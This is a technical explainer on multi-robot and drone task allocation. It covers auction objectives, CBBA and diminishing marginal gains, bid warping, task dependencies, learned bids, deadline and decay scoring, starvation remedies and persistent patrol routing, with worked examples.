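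The guarantees for the other two objectives are weaker and follow from the min-sum guarantee. With $n$ robots, the total distance of any plan is at most $n$ times its longest route. So if an auction's total is at most twice the smallest possible total, its longest route is at most $2n$ times the best achievable. With $m$ targets, its average wait is at most $2m$ times the best achievable, because each robot's route length is also one of the $m$ arrival times.

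Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008), in *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing*, give the same factors of 2 and $2n$ for a faster, tree-based rule. Each robot bids using the shortest network that joins it to its targets, and turns the network into a route only at the end. For their five robots, the guarantee is a factor of 2 for total distance but 10 for finishing time. For designers who need a better guarantee on time, *An Approximation Algorithm for Time Optimal Multi-Robot Routing* presents a method without an auction that always finishes within 5 times the best possible time, for any number of robots.

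### What the tests measured

In practice, auctions do much better than these limits. Dias and colleagues report results for two simulated robots and ten scattered targets. The last row shows the best possible value in each column, and each of these values generally requires a different plan.

| Bidding rule | Total distance | Longest route | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-sum | 193.5 | 168.5 | 79.2 |
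| Min-max | 219.2 | 125.8 | 61.4 |
| Min-average | 219.2 | 128.5 | 59.1 |
| Best possible | 189.2 | 109.3 | 55.5 |

Each rule does best on its own objective, coming within 2% of the optimum for total distance, 15% for the longest route and 7% for average wait. But the min-sum rule's longest route is 54% above the optimum, so a commander who wanted the earliest finish would lose far more by choosing the wrong objective than by accepting an auction's imperfect plan for the right one.

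The trade-off between distance and finish time depends on how the targets are arranged. With scattered targets, the min-max rule used 13% more distance than the min-sum rule and finished 25% sooner. With clustered targets, it used 8% more and finished only 7% sooner. In another of the tutorial's examples, the min-average rule used 48% more distance than the min-sum rule to shorten the average wait by 7%. A commander short of batteries might well refuse that trade, but the min-average rule has no term for distance, so it favors the shorter average wait however much distance that adds.

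The method of picking winners also matters. In *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing*, Koenig and colleagues (2008) first award the target for which the second-best robot would be much worse than the best. On the line with two robots, that is target 2, which robot 2 can reach by travelling 1 km, while robot 1 would have to travel 3 km. Robot 1 then wins target 1, and the plan is optimal. In their experiments, this method lowered the team's cost in three of four combinations of objective and capacity limit.

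All these figures are planned distances. Schneider, Balas and colleagues, in *Evaluating auction-based task allocation in multi-robot teams*, had three simulated ground robots carry out the plans in an office building with eight targets, and measured how far they drove and when the last one finished. When the robots started close together, the results for one set of targets were:

| Method | Total distance (m) | Time to finish (s) |
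|---|---|---|
| Sequential auction | 28.7 | 435 |
| Targets dealt out in turn | 35.4 | 478 |
| Parallel auction | 32.3 | 1,056 |

In the parallel auction, one robot won every target and the other two never moved. The total distance was only 13% more than in the sequential auction, which would look acceptable in a report that listed only distance, but the mission took more than twice as long. Assigning targets to the robots in turn, regardless of location, led to more driving than the parallel auction but finished in less than half the time.

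### One objective for patrol, another for an accident

In *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Chakraa, Guérin and colleagues (2025) match the team objective to the situation. Their drones take measurements around industrial sites. For a routine patrol, the planner uses min-sum, with costs measured in energy. After an accident, when information is urgent, it uses min-max, with costs measured in time.

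The min-sum and min-max objectives were both tested with real drones at a fire-engineering site in Normandy, with 15 measurements to take and four drones available, carrying different sensors. The min-sum plan used only two of the drones, which between them carried all four types of sensor. The min-max plan used all four drones. The calculated costs closely followed battery use for the min-sum plan and flight time for the min-max plan.

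The batteries drained fastest in the first 50 seconds, during take-off and stabilisation, but the min-sum formula counts only travel between points on the map. Each extra drone therefore uses more energy than the formula includes, which suggests that the min-sum plan's grounding of two drones was even better justified than the formula implied.

Both min-sum and min-max are defensible for patrol. Dias and colleagues list facility surveillance under min-max, and that surely includes patrolling an industrial site. If the patrol finds nothing on most days, saving batteries with min-sum makes sense. But if the patrol is meant to catch a leak early, a plan that leaves half the drones on the ground may be a poor one.

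Switching objectives has a practical advantage over setting a weight like $\lambda$, because a site manager can more easily say whether there has been an accident than how much extra battery to use to save a minute. But the two experiments were separate flights, so they don't show how well a team would switch mid-patrol. The rule also doesn't cover a suspected leak, for which the manager would still have to decide how much extra flying an earlier answer is worth.

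## Score functions in auctions between drones

The sequential auction awards one task per round, and every drone has to know the result before the next round starts. This is slow when messages have to hop from drone to drone. In *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017) simulated the auction with 20 vehicles and 200 tasks, and it needed nearly 2,000 rounds of messages on average.

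The *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009, is much faster because each drone bids on several tasks at once and the team resolves the conflicts afterwards. It is now a standard auction for drone teams, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) includes a version of it in its benchmark. However, CBBA is guaranteed to work only if the score function has a particular property, and the score functions for some ordinary military priorities don't have it.

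### Building a bundle and giving parts of it back

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone builds a *bundle* alone, a list of tasks in the order it chose them. For every task not in its bundle, the drone tries each position in its route and calculates the *marginal gain*, the amount its score would rise. It ignores tasks on which another drone has already bid more, adds the remaining task with the largest gain to its bundle, and records that gain as its bid. It then repeats the calculation with the longer bundle, and stops when the bundle is full or no remaining task offers a positive gain that would be a winning bid.

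In the second phase, each drone sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task, the name of the bidder, and timestamps that show how recent its information is. A drone that finds a higher bid on one of its tasks drops that task and everything it added to the bundle afterwards. The phases repeat until the bids stop changing.

Suppose a drone bids 9 on a radar, 6 on a bridge and 4 on a junction, in that order, and then learns that another drone has bid 7 on the bridge. It keeps the radar and drops the bridge. It also drops the junction, even though nobody has outbid it there, because it calculated the bid of 4 on the assumption that it would also visit the bridge. Without the bridge, it may reach the junction sooner and be able to bid 5. Johnson (2012) explains in *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that keeping the old bid would be too conservative and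 could degrade the plan.

### Diminishing marginal gain

Let $c_i(j \mid b)$ be the marginal gain when drone $i$ adds task $j$ to bundle $b$. CBBA requires *diminishing marginal gain*:

$$c_i(j \mid b) \;\ge\; c_i(j \mid b \cup \{k\}) \quad \text{for every bundle } b \text{ and every other task } k$$

Holding other tasks never makes a new task worth more to a drone. Mathematicians call the general version of this property *submodularity*. The missiles in the first section also have it, since the first one sent at a target was worth 3 and the second only 0.5.

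A reward that shrinks with time also meets the condition. Suppose task $j$ is worth $R_j$ if a drone reaches it immediately, and the value falls by a fixed percentage every minute, so that the drone's bid is

$$c_i(j \mid b) = \lambda^{\tau_j(b)} R_j, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where $\tau_j(b)$ is the arrival time. A detour to another task can only make the drone arrive later, because the direct route is never longer than a route with an extra stop. With $R_j = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ per minute, the bid is 6.0 for an arrival after 10 minutes and 4.9 if a detour delays it to 14. This holds for any discount rate; the choice of rate is a matter for the next section.

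The argument also needs Johnson's rule that a new task may not change the arrival times of tasks already in the route. If it could, and the bid counted the delay, the condition might fail, because a task's marginal gain can rise once the drone has accepted a detour and another task along it adds almost no further delay. The rule sometimes lowers the score, which Johnson accepts so that other drones can rely on the bids.

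The loss can be large. In the earlier example, a drone has a lone target 4 km to the west and five targets 5 km to the east. Each target is worth 10 and loses 5% of its remaining value with each kilometre flown. The drone bids on the lone target first because it is nearest, and can't later put the others ahead of it in its route. It scores about 34, whereas going east first would score about 44.

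### Where the proofs use it

Under this condition, holding other tasks can only lower a drone's bids, which ensures that the drones eventually agree. No drone can ever bid more on any task than the highest bid made with an empty bundle. The drone that made that bid puts the task first in its bundle, so it can't lose the task by dropping an earlier one. Once every drone has received the bid, they all treat the task as taken. The same reasoning then applies to the highest remaining bid, and so on for the other tasks. If a message needs at most $D$ hops to reach the farthest drone, $N$ tasks are settled within $N \times D$ rounds. The result is the same as if a central auctioneer had awarded the tasks one at a time to the highest bidder.

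The same condition guarantees at least 50% of the best possible score, provided that extra tasks never lower a drone's score. Suppose the auction awards task $k$ for a gain of $g_k$, so that its total score is the sum of all the $g_k$. Now suppose every drone keeps the tasks it won and also receives its tasks from the best plan. When the auction awarded task $k$, the drone that gets it in the best plan could have bid at most $g_k$ for it. That drone has only gained other tasks since then, so task $k$ still adds at most $g_k$. The extra tasks together therefore add no more than the auction's own score, and the combined score is at most twice the auction's. Since extra tasks never lower a drone's score, the combined score is also at least as high as the best plan's, so the best plan scores at most twice as much as the auction.

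In practice, CBBA usually achieves much more than half of the optimal score. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues (2011) give a figure of over 90% in simulations.

The 50% guarantee applies to scores and doesn't carry over to distances. If the best plan earns 1,000 points for its tasks and loses 100 for flying 100 km, it scores 900. A plan with half that score could complete the same tasks but fly 550 km. Rodriguez and colleagues apply the guarantee to min-sum in their work on learned bids. A later paper by Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), limits it to maximising a total score and describes the guarantees for min-sum as considerably weaker.

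### Two targets on one road

Travel costs alone can break the condition of diminishing marginal gains. Suppose two tasks lie 10 km and 11 km from a drone along the same road, each worth 8, and flying costs 1 per km with no return trip. The drone scores 8 − 10 = −2 for the nearer task alone, 8 − 11 = −3 for the farther task alone, and 16 − 11 = 5 for both. Once the drone has the nearer task, the farther task's marginal gain rises from −3 to 5 − (−2) = 7.

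The two tasks together are worth the fuel, but a CBBA drone looks at one task at a time, finds that neither has a positive gain, and stays on the ground. Adding more drones at the same starting point doesn't help. The auctions in the previous section didn't have this problem because the team had to visit every target, so a drone won each one even at a loss. CBBA lets drones leave tasks undone, which is useful when some tasks aren't worth the fuel.

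Many military tasks are worth more when other tasks are also done, even without travel costs. Locating a radio transmitter takes bearings from two different places, because a single bearing gives only a direction. A chain of relay drones is useless until the last drone is in place. In Whitten and colleagues' simulated missions, a strike drone can't engage a target unless a sensor drone measures the target's position at the same time. They name rules of engagement as the main source of such dependencies.

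A score of this kind can also prevent two drones from reaching any agreement. Drone A is at the start of a 12 km road and drone B is at the end, with targets at 5 km and 7 km, each worth 6. Drone A bids 6 − 5 = 1 on its nearer target, then 6 − 2 = 4 on the other, which is only 2 km farther. Drone B does the same from its end. When they exchange bids, each drone's bid of 1 loses to the other's 4, so each drops its first target and also its second, because the second bid assumed a trip from the first target.

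In the next round, each drone has the other recorded as holding its nearer target with a bid of 4, which it can't beat. The farther target alone is worth 6 − 7 = −1. Neither drone bids, so they exchange empty lists. This returns them to their starting state, and they repeat the same cycle of bids forever.

### Scores rewritten to suit the auction

Designers usually work around this by changing the score so that a task's travel cost depends only on its distance from the drone's starting point. The cost then never falls when the drone adds other tasks to its bundle, so the condition holds.

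On the 12 km road, drone A now bids 1 on its nearer target and nothing on the other, which appears to cost 7. Drone B does the same, so each drone visits one target and the team scores 2. A single drone could have visited both targets for a score of 12 − 7 = 5.

In *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues compared this workaround with the true score on larger maps. In a mission with two drones and 30 tasks, the altered score made the drones choose the tasks closest to their starting points instead of those closest to their routes. Its predictions of the mission score were also usually inaccurate. Replanning in flight can reduce the effect of these errors, but each new plan tends to differ a lot from the last.

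The altered formula no longer matches the commander's objective. A commander who wants to save fuel cares about the fuel the drones will actually burn, but the formula counts what they would burn if they made a separate trip from their starting points to each task. Johnson's thesis explains that the form of the travel penalty depends on the algorithm "for algorithmic convergence reasons".

Other methods impose similar limits. Liu and colleagues accept only objectives for which an empty plan scores zero, an extra assignment never lowers the score, and the gain from an assignment never rises as others are added. These conditions suit sensor coverage, where a second camera on the same area adds less than the first. They exclude tasks that are useful only as a pair. They also exclude tasks whose cost may exceed their value, unless the designer moves the cost from the objective into a constraint.

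An officer could fix this case by raising the weight of the two tasks on the first road from 8 to 11. The first bid then becomes 1, so the drone goes and completes both. But if the officer raises the weight for every target of that type, a drone will also fly 10 km to a single isolated target, which is a loss because the target's true value is 8. The weight would then no longer measure how much fuel the target is worth.

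### Bid warping

Johnson and colleagues' alternative, *bid warping*, leaves the score alone and changes only what the drones tell each other. A drone still ranks tasks by their true marginal gain. When it announces a bid, it lowers the number if necessary so that it never exceeds its previous bid in the bundle:

$$\bar c_{ij} = \min\left(c_{ij},\; \bar c_{i,\text{last}}\right)$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the true gain and $\bar c_{i,\text{last}}$ is the drone's bid on the last task it added to its bundle. The drone's score appears to the rest of the team to have diminishing gains.

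On the 12 km road, drones A and B now each announce 1 and 1 instead of 1 and 4. Ties go to the drone with the lower number. If that is A, it wins both targets.

| Bidding rule | Each drone's bids (nearer, farther target) | Outcome | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True marginal gain | 1, 4 | The drones never agree | 0 |
| Distance from starting point | 1, −1 | Each drone visits one target | 2 |
| Warped marginal gain | 1, 1 | Drone A visits both | 5 |

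Johnson and colleagues prove that warped bids settle within $2ND$ rounds for any score that always returns the same value for the same inputs. This includes scores that involve chance, such as uncertain travel times, provided that the drone reuses the same random samples in each calculation. The 2009 paper had suggested never letting a bid on a task rise from one round to the next. In Johnson and colleagues' two-drone example, this rule drives the bids to zero and neither drone takes a task.

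In the simulations, warped CBBA scored as well as the sequential auction in far fewer rounds. It also clearly outscored CBBA with the workaround, and with 200 tasks a gap remained at 20 vehicles.

The guarantee on quality is weaker. If extra tasks never lower the score, the best plan scores at most $2 + \varepsilon$ times as much as the warped auction's plan, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the score departs from diminishing gains. When gains do diminish, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the auction's plan is guaranteed at least half the best plan's score, as before. However, Johnson and colleagues say that no useful $\varepsilon$ exists for the fuel costs in their own simulations. The good results in those simulations depend on tasks being scattered at random, because a greedy choice then rarely does much harm.

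Bid warping also doesn't help with the two tasks at 10 and 11 km, because the first bid is still −2 and warping can only lower bids. Johnson and colleagues describe the same failure on a larger scale, with all the drones in one corner of the map and all the tasks in the opposite one. Any task a drone takes first would lower its score, so the final allocation is empty. They attribute this to adding tasks one at a time, so the problem affects every auction that builds its allocation that way.

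Bid warping is still in use. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies it to observation satellites, whose scores come from a scheduling program and don't strictly have diminishing gains. The original stopping rule, which requires several rounds without new messages, would take too long for these satellites.

### Telling the auction which tasks belong together

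Whitten and colleagues represent dependencies between tasks as explicit constraints. For each pair of related tasks, the designer records in a table whether one requires the other, both require each other, or they exclude each other. The designer enters timing constraints in a second table, for example that the strike and sensor drones must arrive within 20 seconds of each other.

If a damage assessment requires a strike but not the reverse, a drone may bid on the assessment only after another drone has taken the strike. This rule fails when a strike and a sensor task require each other, because the drones would wait for each other to bid first. A drone may therefore bid on either task before the other has been taken. It gives up the task after a set number of rounds without a partner, and it may try only a limited number of times.

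The designer can also use the tables to reward cooperation. Suppose one drone tracking a vehicle is worth 4 and two are worth 12. The designer creates two tasks worth 6 each that require each other, and a solo task worth 4 that excludes both.

Whitten and colleagues tested their method with 16 simulated drones: three for strikes, five with sensors that can support a strike, and eight that can only take images. A strike was worth up to 100, a damage assessment 50 and an intelligence task 10. Ordinary CBBA assigned about as many tasks as their method, but many of them were impossible to carry out because a partner was missing. CBBA's score levelled off after about ten groups of related tasks, while the new method's score kept rising up to 30 groups, the most they tried.

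The new method needs more computation than ordinary CBBA, and its number of messages grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas CBBA's stayed about constant. It also introduces parameters that affect priorities even though they don't look like weights, such as how long a drone waits for a partner. If drones give up too quickly, the team may abandon a strike worth 100 in favour of intelligence tasks worth 10, but waiting too long delays the end of the auction. The mission's stated priorities don't determine how long drones should wait, so someone has to choose.

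The two tasks on the first road need a different approach, because the drone has to consider them together before it bids. An officer could merge them into one task worth 16, which would score 5 and attract a bid. A combinatorial auction would group the tasks automatically, but Johnson rejects bidding on whole bundles, partly because two bundles conflict whenever they share a task.

The grouping method by Rodriguez and colleagues links each task to its nearest neighbour to form short chains, and the drones bid on whole chains. A drone can also split a chain or take one over from another drone. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method in 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, measuring quality as the shortest possible total distance divided by the distance in the auction's plan. The median was about 97% for grouping and 81–84% for CBBA, and grouping needed no more rounds than CBBA.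 Every robot could communicate with every other in these tests, so they don't show how well grouping works with poor radio links.

### Learned bids

In May 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues replaced CBBA's marginal gain with the output of a neural network. Each robot feeds the network its information about the tasks, its route and the current bids, and the network returns a bid for every task. The robots still exchange bids as they do in CBBA.

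They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. The training set had 1,000 random worlds with 5 robots and 10 to 20 tasks. An exact solver provided the best plan for each world, and the reward after each round was

$$r = w_D r_D + w_C r_C + w_A r_A$$

The three terms measure improvements in total distance, the number of tasks assigned and agreement with the best plan. This is another weighted sum, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't report the weights. The solver and complete information about the team were available only during training. Afterwards, each robot bids using its own information.

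The best results came from a simple network that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an engineer can see how each one affects a bid. Its median quality, by the same measure as above, was about 90% with 5 robots and 87% with 20. But these figures exclude tests in which the robots never agreed on a plan, which were 95 of 1,000 with 5 robots and 7 of 1,000 with 20.

A network with a memory of earlier rounds always reached agreement. It beat CBBA by about 5 percentage points with 5 robots, but by almost nothing with 20. Both this network and the simple one were slower than CBBA. CBBA's slower runs took 6 to 9 rounds. The network with memory took 11 to 13 in comparable runs, and the simple one took up to 21.

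The failures to agree are unsurprising, since nothing forces the learned bids to have diminishing gains. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that CBBA's guarantees may therefore no longer apply. For a drone team, an almost one-in-ten chance of having no agreed plan is a serious drawback, even with shorter routes, especially as the hand-designed grouping method did better on similar test worlds.

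The learned bids also can't yet reflect a commander's priorities, because the network is trained only to keep total distance short, with every task equally important. Rodriguez and colleagues list task rewards among the inputs they may add later.

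## Deadlines, decaying value and tasks that are never served

In CBBA's usual score, a task loses a fixed percentage of its value every minute. Designers can also make the score depend on time in other ways, each suited to a different kind of target.

### Four ways to score a late arrival

Suppose a target is worth $R = 10$, a drone reaches it after $\tau$ minutes, and the deadline is $T = 30$ minutes. The table uses a lateness penalty of $p = 0.5$ per minute, a half-life of $h = 30$ minutes and a value after the step of $R' = 4$.

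| Form | Score | At 20 min | At 31 min | At 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard window | $R$ if $\tau \le T$, otherwise not allowed | 10 | not allowed | not allowed |
| Lateness penalty | $R - p \max(0, \tau - T)$ | 10 | 9.5 | −5 |
| Exponential decay | $R \cdot 2^{-\tau/h}$ | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Step loss | $R$ if $\tau \le T$, otherwise $R'$ | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A hard time window suits a task such as photographing a convoy as it crosses a bridge at a known time, because there is nothing to photograph afterwards. The deadline also needs a definition of "on time", which could mean arriving or finishing by then. In *CC-OPI*, a drone has to arrive by the deadline but may finish the delivery later. This distinction matters when each delivery takes at least five minutes.

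A lateness penalty suits supplies that a unit will still need after the deadline. The penalty must also keep growing for tasks that no vehicle serves, or skipping a task could score better than completing it late. In the example, a delivery made after 50 minutes scores below zero. If skipping scores zero, the planner will then drop the delivery even though the unit still needs it.

Exponential decay suits a target that may leave at any moment. If a truck has a 13% chance of driving off each minute, the chance that it is still there halves about every five minutes, and the decayed value is the drone's expected gain. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, recommend the formula for searches where uncertainty grows with time and for service routes where clients become less satisfied. The second use is more doubtful,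 because a dissatisfied client still wants the delivery even as the formula reduces the planner's incentive to make it.

A step loss suits photographs that are needed for a morning briefing but keep some value afterwards. Once the briefing has started, further delay adds no loss, so the planner will schedule the target after any task that can still lose value.

### The truck before the radar

Suppose a drone can visit a radar worth 10, whose value halves every 30 minutes, and a truck worth 6, whose value halves every 5 minutes. The drone reaches whichever it visits first at 5 minutes and the other at 15 minutes.

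| Order | Radar | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck first | 7.07 | 3.00 | 10.07 |
| Radar first | 8.91 | 0.75 | 9.66 |

The planner sends the drone to the truck first, even though the radar has the higher weight, because delaying the truck loses 2.25 points and delaying the radar loses only 1.84. The radar would go first only if its weight were above about 12.2.

This may be what the commander wants, since the drone still visits the radar. But the order now depends as much on the half-lives as on the weights, and the half-lives may have come from an analyst's guess about how long trucks stay parked.

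Shortening a target's half-life can also delay the drone's visit to it. If an officer thinks the truck is even more urgent and shortens its half-life to 3 minutes, the planner sends the drone to the radar first, because the truck would lose most of its value before the drone could reach it. That order scores 9.10, against 8.96 for visiting the truck first. The drone visits the truck first only if the truck's half-life is between about 3.3 and 13.9 minutes. Going to the radar first is reasonable if the truck really will have left, but it is the opposite of what an officer wants if they shortened the half-life only to make the drone hurry.

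*CC-OPI* handles urgency differently, with a bonus that increases as the deadline approaches. If a drone will reach a task with $s$ minutes to spare, and $s$ is below a safety threshold $s_0$, the bonus is

$$\beta \left(\frac{s_0 - s}{s}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The bonus makes the task harder for another drone to take over. With a threshold of 10 minutes and $\kappa = 1$, it is $\beta$ at 5 minutes to spare and $9\beta$ at 1 minute. Once there is no time to spare, the drone announces that it is abandoning the task, so a small delay can move a task from the strongest protection to none.

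### When top-priority tasks keep arriving

A task *starves* if it stays feasible but no vehicle ever serves it, because another task always scores higher. Suppose one drone can serve six tasks an hour, and six top-priority and two low-priority tasks arrive every hour. Under a strict ranking, the drone never reaches the low-priority tasks. A weighted sum with weights of 10 and 3 gives the same result if all tasks take the same amount of time.

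Decay makes low-priority tasks even less likely to be served. If a task worth 3 has a half-life of 5 minutes, it is worth only 0.75 after 10 minutes. A new task of the same type is worth 3, so a drone with spare time will serve the new one first, and a task that has been passed over once is unlikely to be served later.

The usual remedy is *ageing*, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. A weight that starts at 3 and grows by 0.5 a minute passes a fixed weight of 10 after 14 minutes. *Prioritized Planning for Continuous-time Lifelong Multi-agent Pathfinding* (2025), which plans collision-free routes for robots, makes a task's priority proportional to how long it has gone uncompleted. Only one task has priority at any time, and idle robots move aside for the robot serving it.

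In the example, ageing moves each low-priority task ahead of all the top-priority ones once it has waited 14 minutes. The drone then serves both low-priority tasks each hour, but only four of the six top-priority ones. If the top-priority tasks age at the same rate, a low-priority task goes ahead of a top-priority one only if it arrived more than 14 minutes earlier. In the long run, the drone then serves three quarters of each kind.

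Ageing also does little to offset exponential decay. If the planner multiplies the growing weight by a value that halves every 5 minutes, the product peaks after about a minute and falls to 1.3 after 15 minutes, even though the weight has risen to 10.5 by then.

Instead of using ageing, an officer can reserve some capacity for low-priority tasks, require a minimum level of service as a constraint, or have the planner minimise the largest weighted wait, where a task's weighted wait is its waiting time multiplied by its weight. The table shows the long-run results in the example.

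| Rule | Top-priority tasks served per hour (of 6) | Low-priority tasks served per hour (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 6 | 0 |
| One slot in six reserved for low priority | 5 | 1 |
| Constraint that the drone serves every low-priority task | 4 | 2 |
| Ageing of low-priority tasks only | 4 | 2 |
| Smallest longest weighted wait, weights 10 and 3 | about 5 | about 1 |

Eight tasks arrive each hour and the drone can serve only six, so every rule in the table leaves two tasks an hour undone. The rules differ only in which tasks they leave undone.

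Reserved capacity is easy to explain to a commander, but it wastes flying time if the drone keeps the slot free when no low-priority task is waiting. A minimum service level protects low-priority tasks but reduces service to all the others. If the commander also requires the drone to serve every top-priority task, no plan meets both requirements. Minimising the longest weighted wait spreads the shortage across tasks and makes the weights fairly intuitive, since a task with weight 3 may wait about three times as long as one with weight 10.

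A theoretical guarantee against starvation may not help with overload either. Bychkov (2026), in *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, lists "starvation-freedom" among the formal guarantees of a drone swarm design. But the paper defines this as no drone going without work indefinitely, so it doesn't cover tasks. A separate guarantee states that every task eventually receives drones if capable ones are available, but that condition fails in the example, where the drone is never available. The design also puts tasks from the operator ahead of those the swarm discovers itself, so the discovered tasks would presumably starve first. Bychkov supports the guarantees only with theory and leaves simulation to future work.

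### Waiting times for priority classes

How long must low-priority targets wait when the team does have enough capacity? Pavone, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing with Multiple Classes of Demands*, studied this for vehicles that serve targets appearing at random times and places. The targets belong to $m$ priority classes, and the objective is to minimise

$$c_1 D_1 + c_2 D_2 + \dots + c_m D_m$$

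where $D_k$ is the average delay for class $k$ and $c_k$ is its weight.

These weights apply to classes, so they can be misleading. If 90% of the targets are trucks and 10% are radars, equal weights give each radar nine times the priority of each truck. To treat every target equally, an officer would have to weight trucks 0.9 and radars 0.1.

Whether the queue stays finite depends on the *load*, the fraction of the vehicles' time that work at the targets takes up:

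$$\rho = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k r_k s_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of vehicles, $r_k$ is the rate at which targets of class $k$ arrive, and $s_k$ is the average time a vehicle spends at each one. With two drones, 10 arrivals an hour and 10 minutes at each target, the load is 100/120, or 0.83. If the load reaches 1, no policy can keep the queue from growing forever.

The load $\rho$ doesn't include travel time because targets get closer together as they accumulate, so each one requires less flying. This saving depends on having a long queue. Near full load, delays grow as $1/(1-\rho)^2$, so raising the load from 0.8 to 0.9 makes them about four times as long. A team that seems to cope with its low-priority targets can therefore start to neglect them after a small rise in arrivals.

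Pavone and colleagues proved a lower bound on the weighted delay by relaxing the problem so that vehicles can serve some classes without travelling to them. With equal arrival rates, the solution to this easier problem gives the top three classes waits in the ratio 1:3:5. The weights affect these waits only by setting the order of the classes, so raising the top class's weight further does not change them.

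Their practical policy, *Separate Queues*, divides the area into equal regions with one vehicle each. Each vehicle repeatedly picks a class at random, with probability equal to the class's weight, and flies the shortest tour of all the waiting targets in that class. This is a form of reserved capacity, and no class with a positive weight starves as long as the load is below 1. But the waits can be very unequal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the delay formula implies that the lower class waits nine times as long as the upper.

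Near full load, the policy's weighted delay is at most $2m^2$ times the best possible, regardless of the number of vehicles, the weights or the arrival rates. That is 8 times for two classes and 32 times for four. The proof compares an upper bound for the policy with the lower bound for any policy. Apart from a common factor, they are

$$m \left( \sum_k \sqrt{c_k r_k} \right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2} \sum_k c_k r_k$$

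The square of a sum of $m$ numbers is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares, which gives the factor of $2m^2$.

A factor of 32 is large, but Pavone and colleagues suspect that some of it comes from a weak lower bound. In their simulations with one vehicle and four classes, the policy's delay averaged 72–80% of its upper bound. They also compared it with a policy that ignores priorities and puts all targets on one tour. That policy can be worse by any factor when low-priority targets vastly outnumber the important ones, because the important ones wait while the vehicle serves the rest.

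### Sites that need repeated visits

In surveillance, a task is never finished, and the question is how long each site goes between visits. Alamdari, Fata and Smith (2012), in *Persistent Monitoring in Discrete Environments*, minimise

$$\max_v \; \phi_v L_v$$

where $\phi_v$ is the weight of site $v$ and $L_v$ is the longest gap between two visits to it. No site can starve under this objective, because a site that the robot stops visiting has an infinite gap. An average doesn't give this protection. If nine sites wait 1 minute and the tenth waits 91, the average is 10 minutes, the same as if all ten waited 10.

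The weights can change which route is best. Suppose a headquarters with weight 1 has six outposts around it, each with weight 1/7. Each outpost is 1 minute from the headquarters and 2 minutes from the next outpost. The shortest tour of all seven sites takes 12 minutes and visits the headquarters once, so its cost is 12. If the drone instead returns to the headquarters after every outpost, the gap there is only 2 minutes. The outposts still wait 12 minutes, but their weighted wait is 12/7, so the cost falls to 2. With $n$ sites in this arrangement, the cost of the shortest tour is $n-1$ times that of the better route.

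The best route can be so long before it repeats that no fast algorithm could write it down, so Alamdari and colleagues use an approximation. It groups the sites by weight: at least half the top weight, between a quarter and a half, and so on. Each lap includes the top site, about half of the next group and about a quarter of the one after that. The cost exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of sites.

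They applied this to a police patrol of twelve intersections in San Francisco, weighting each by the number of crimes near it in August 2012. The intersection with the most crimes, 133, had a longest gap between visits of 1,159 seconds, or about 19 minutes. For the five with the fewest crimes, the longest gap was 4,206 seconds, or about 70 minutes.

Bush and Hyde, one of these five, had 64 crimes and the highest expected number of crimes between visits. Its weight fell just short of half the top weight, so the algorithm put it in the lower group. With three more crimes, it would have been in the same group as an intersection with 74 crimes and a gap of 46 minutes. A commander who saw only the weights would not expect such a jump.

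Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring*, extend the problem to several robots. They note that the longest wait over a whole mission may come from its first few minutes, while the robots are still spreading out. Two strategies can then have the same score even if one is much better afterwards. Their objective therefore ignores an initial period.

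They also describe earlier work on the reverse problem of finding the fewest robots that can keep every site's wait below a given limit. This is useful when a mission requires a minimum service level, because if the current team can't meet the limits, the commander can see how many more drones are needed.

### Replanning that sends drones back and forth

Scores that depend on time and new information change during the flight, so a planner can recalculate the allocation many times. If it reacts to every small change, drones may waste time switching between targets. Bertuccelli and colleagues call this *churning*. They explain that a planner that reacts immediately to noisy sensor readings follows the noise, and that constant reassignment may also lead human operators to make more errors.

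Decay partly protects against this. Suppose a drone is halfway between two equally valuable targets, and both lose 5% of their value each minute. After a minute's flight towards one of them, that target scores about 11% more than the other, because it is a minute closer and the other a minute farther. A new reading has to change the targets' relative value by more than that to turn the drone around. This protection isn't enough early in a flight or when readings are very noisy.

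A direct remedy is a switching threshold. In *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026), a task moves from one robot to another only if the move improves the score by at least a set percentage. With a threshold of 10%, a robot that scores 10 keeps its task against a rival that scores 10.5, but loses it to one that scores 11.5. Someone has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, tasks still move between robots because of noise in the scores, and if it is too high, the robots miss real improvements.

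*CC-OPI* locks a task once its assigned drone is serving it or is within about 50 metres, so other drones can't take it. The simulations compared this with a version of CBBA that also replans in flight but has no lock. With 10 drones, 30 tasks and a radio range of 250 metres, the median number of reassignments per run was 660 under CBBA and 19 under *CC-OPI*. These counts exaggerate the difference, because when a CBBA drone loses a task, any others it drops as a result also count as reassignments. But CBBA also needed about twice as many messages per completed task.

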